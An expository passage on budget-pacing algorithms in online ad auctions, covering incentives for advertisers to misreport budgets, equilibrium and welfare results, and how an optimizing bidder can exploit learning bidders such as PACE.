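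The bidder's regret over T auctions is of order √T, ignoring logarithms, if it always sees the highest rival bid. Under mild assumptions about its values, the same rate holds if it sees that bid only after losing. Buyers on Google's exchange get enough information to achieve this rate. But the guarantee assumes that rival bids come from a fixed distribution, so it doesn't cover a rival like B that reacts.

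If all bidders reason this way, none has an incentive to stay at the first-price pacing equilibrium. *Contextual Standard Auctions with Budgets* (2021) derives an equilibrium in which each bidder scales down its value to respect its budget, then bids below that scaled value, as a bidder without a budget would bid below its value in an ordinary first-price auction.

### How much bidders gained in simulations

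Conitzer and colleagues measured these gains in small random markets with 2, 4, 6 or 8 bidders and between 4 and 14 items. They generated five markets for each combination, 120 in all. Every bidder wanted every item, with values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and almost all bidders exhausted their budgets. They computed the first-price pacing equilibrium of each market, then let one bidder change its bids while the others kept their multipliers.

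When a bidder that abandoned the learning rule could bid separately on each item, the largest gain in a market was sometimes quite high, though it fell as the number of bidders grew. When the bidder could change only its multiplier, the largest gain was usually near zero with six or more bidders.

The same paper also tested false reports. A bidder could multiply its reported values and reported budget by separate factors between 0.1 and 1.1, and the simulation recomputed the equilibrium each time. With four bidders, almost no bidder gained by misreporting.

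Budgets also affected how much bidders gained by deviating from the learning rule. In markets with doubled budgets, bidders with higher multipliers, who pay closer to full value, tended to gain more.

These markets are favorable to the learning rule because when everyone wants every item, the runner-up's bid is often close to the winner's. An advertiser with unusual tastes, like A, can gain much more by abandoning the rule. Conitzer and colleagues ran a similar test for second-price auctions by having one bidder misreport its budget and its value for a generic item. They found a profitable false report in only 1 of the 50 markets in one set, and the incentive to misreport fell as markets grew.

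### False budgets when only value matters

An advertiser can misstate its budget even if its software uses a single multiplier and so can't choose bids item by item. Suppose A reports slightly more than 0.25 instead of 0.5. Its software bids that amount for item 1 and still wins it every time. The learning rule still converges, but to the market-clearing prices for the reported budgets, about 0.25 and 0.5. These prices don't clear the market for the true budgets, because A would have about 0.25 left and could spend it on half of item 2, which B is already buying in full.

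A gains nothing from the false report if it cares only about value. It wins all of item 1 and none of item 2 with any reported budget from 0.25 to 1.5. If it reports less than 0.25, it loses part of item 1. It would have to report more than 1.5, three times its actual budget, to win any of item 2.

Alimohammadi and colleagues prove in general that when all bidding software in first-price auctions uses a single multiplier, an advertiser who wants as much value as possible does best by truthfully reporting its budget or its limit on average cost per sale. Reporting a lower budget never wins more value, and reporting a higher one leads the software to overspend.

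In *Mechanism Design via Market Clearing-Prices for Value Maximizers*, Liu, Shen and Wang prove a similar result for bidders who have both a budget and a return-on-spend target. Reporting a higher target can only lower the bidder's multiplier, while reporting a lower one either changes nothing or brings the return below the bidder's true target. The theorem requires rivals to report truthfully, in addition to the paper's general assumptions. Both results compare equilibria, so they don't cover what a bidder might gain while the software is still learning.

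They also don't stop an advertiser from getting around the single multiplier. Alimohammadi and colleagues warn that advertisers may split one campaign into several. In the two-bidder market, A could run one campaign for item 1 with a budget of 1/3 and another for item 2 with a budget of 1/6, which would give it a separate multiplier for each item. The prices become 1/3 and 2/3, and A's value rises to 3.25, the same as when it chose its bids itself.

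### Where false reports can win more value

Truthful reporting can fail if the software chooses the best bid for each item instead of using a single multiplier. It can also fail in second-price auctions. Alimohammadi and colleagues give an example with these values:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertiser 1 | 2.1 | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| Advertiser 2 | 1 | 20 | 25 | 100 |

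The two advertisers have budgets of 20 and 49, each item goes to a single winner, and the software uses one multiplier per advertiser. When both report truthfully, one equilibrium has multipliers of 0.7 and 0.91, and advertiser 1 wins the first two items for 19.11. If advertiser 1 reports a budget of only 10, one equilibrium has multipliers of 1 and about 0.22, and advertiser 1 wins the first three items for 10.

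The smaller budget rules out the original outcome. Advertiser 1 could afford the first two items only if its rival's multiplier was below about 0.48. But to lose item 3 to a rival with a multiplier that low, advertiser 1 would have to bid so low that the rival could afford to raise its bids and take item 2 as well.

The false report has at least two possible outcomes, although the paper argues that advertiser 1 must win three items. With multipliers of 0.54 and 1.107, advertiser 1 wins only item 1. The theorem still holds, because it requires only that a false report benefit the advertiser in some equilibrium. But an advertiser who underreports takes a risk, because the gain depends on which equilibrium the software reaches.

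The paper also gives conditions under which truthful reporting is best for two advertisers, even with optimal bidding. The advertisers' values must be closely aligned across items, so that competition is strong on every item. This suggests that false reports matter most where each advertiser has its own part of the market.

### Strategic budgets when money matters

Feng and colleagues study advertisers who care about what they pay. Each gives its bidding software a budget and a maximum bid, and the programs reach the first-price pacing equilibrium for those choices. An advertiser's benefit from extra clicks can level off, and each extra dollar it spends can hurt more than the last.

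This difference in goals explains why truthful reporting is best in the settings of Alimohammadi and colleagues and of Liu, Shen and Wang, but not here. When A reports 0.25 instead of 0.5, it wins the same item and keeps half its money. An advertiser who cares only about value gains nothing from the saved money, but one with another use for it does.

If both A and B value unspent money, their reported budgets may never settle. Once A reports 0.25, B can cut its own report to about 0.083 and still win item 2. A can then cut its report to 0.042. This makes item 1 so cheap that B does better by raising its report to about 0.31, which also wins it 65% of item 1. A responds with 0.156, and the reports keep moving. Feng and colleagues show that a similar market with two bidders and two items has no pure Nash equilibrium.

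Some markets do have an equilibrium when advertisers can choose what budgets to report. Suppose two advertisers without budget limits value the only item at 1 and 0.5. If both report truthfully, the first advertiser pays its full value of 1 and gains nothing. In one equilibrium, both report budgets of 0.5, and the first advertiser wins the item for 0.5. Misreporting budgets lowers the price to the second-highest value, which is still a market-clearing price for bidders without budgets.

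Feng and colleagues prove that in any pure Nash equilibrium, liquid welfare (the most that advertisers would be willing to pay for what they win) is at least half the maximum, and that no better bound is possible. The bound is a quarter if advertisers choose their reports at random, or if they don't know one another's preferences.

In equilibrium, an advertiser can win much less than it would in the best allocation only if prices are high. If prices were low, it could profit by raising its budget. When prices are high, other advertisers are paying them, and those payments make up for the lost value, which is why a bound holds.

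The bounds still hold if advertisers can set only a budget. But if they can set only a maximum bid and don't know one another's preferences, liquid welfare can fall to a share of the maximum that is inversely proportional to the number of advertisers. Without a budget, an advertiser can't protect itself against unexpectedly high spending.

### Exploiting a rival that learns

PACE weights all past auctions equally, so it reacts slowly late in a series, and a patient rival can exploit this. Suppose A knows that B uses PACE. For the first 65% of rounds, A buys only item 1, at just over 0.25, and saves half its budget. A then spends the other half on winning both items in every remaining round. B wins nothing more, but the average value it has won falls gradually, so its multiplier rises only from 0.25 to 0.39 by the end.

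A wins about 3.35 per round on average, compared with 3.25 for the best fixed pattern of bids. B finishes with more than a third of its budget unspent, because PACE doesn't take payments into account.

*Learning vs. Optimizing Bidders in Budgeted Auctions* studies how far a bidder can exploit a rule that does use payments. A learner and an optimizer, each with a budget, compete in T auctions to get as much value as possible. In every auction, their pair of values comes from the same joint distribution. The learner adjusts its multiplier λ by the payment-based rule described earlier, with step size η. The optimizer knows this rule and can predict every bid multiplier the learner will use.

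The paper compares the optimizer's results with a budgeted Stackelberg equilibrium. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player commits to a strategy and the other responds as well as it can. The budgeted version lets the optimizer switch strategies once, because budgets can make switching worthwhile even if the learner responds instantly.

For example, suppose the optimizer in a repeated game has two options. One earns it 3 and costs 3, and the other earns 1 and costs nothing. It can spend an average of 0.5 per round. Both players earn nothing in a round unless their choices match, and the learner does best by matching the option the optimizer is more likely to choose. The optimizer earns at most 1 per round if it uses the same strategy throughout. If it uses the expensive option for the first sixth of the rounds and the free one afterwards, it averages 4/3.

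The optimizer can also gain in a second-price market where both bidders' values are uniform between 0 and 1 and each has a budget of 1 per auction. If both use their equilibrium multiplier of 6, each wins an average value of 1/3 per auction. The optimizer can raise its average to about 0.36 by bidding λ(v/√3 + 1/3) for an item it values at v, where λ is the learning bidder's multiplier.

Under this strategy, the optimizer bids even for worthless items and wins a third of them. These bids raise the price the learner pays when it wins, so the learner lowers its multiplier to about 4.82. The optimizer then pays less for the items it wants. It gains about 8%, while the learner's average value falls by about 12%, to 0.29.

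The paper proves that the optimizer can't do much better than this benchmark, however often it changes its strategy. Over T auctions, the extra value is at most of order T√η + 1/η. With a step size η of order T^(−2/3), this bound is of order T^(2/3), or about 0.01 per auction for a million auctions, ignoring constants.

The proof bounds how much the optimizer can still gain at each level of the learner's multiplier. The optimizer therefore gets only a limited total benefit from pushing the multiplier to a favorable level, even if it does so repeatedly.

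The theorem covers second-price auctions, and first-price auctions if the learner must use a multiplier. It requires that the learner's positive values never fall below some fixed fraction of the optimizer's. Values in whole cents with an upper limit satisfy this condition. Without this condition, the optimizer's extra gain can grow almost in proportion to T.

In the market with A and B, the benchmark for A is 3.25, so the plan that earned A 3.35 against PACE would fail against the payment-based rule. Once B stopped winning, it would pay nothing and would raise its multiplier by the same amount after every auction. With the recommended step size, A's low prices would last only a small part of a long series of auctions.

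A bidder that learns quickly against a stable rival can still be exploited. The same paper notes that in games without budgets, an optimizer can extract extra gains proportional to T from mean-based rules and from online gradient descent. *Strategically-Robust Learning Algorithms for Bidding in First-Price Auctions* (2024) finds that sellers can change reserve prices to exploit mean-based bidders that have no budgets, and it gives an algorithm that resists this.

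The payment-based rule prevents an optimizer from getting more than the benchmark, but the benchmark can exceed what the optimizer would get by following the rule itself. The two amounts are equal when every win is equally valuable, as in the market of Fikioris and colleagues. The rule guarantees each bidder in that market nearly its full share of wins, so a bidder who abandons it can take few wins from the others. If three of four bidders with equal budgets follow the rule for a million auctions, the fourth can win at most 9,000 more than its share of 250,000. Balseiro and Gur's approximate Nash result also implies that the gain from deviating is negligible, but only in large second-price markets where any two bidders rarely compete in the same auction.
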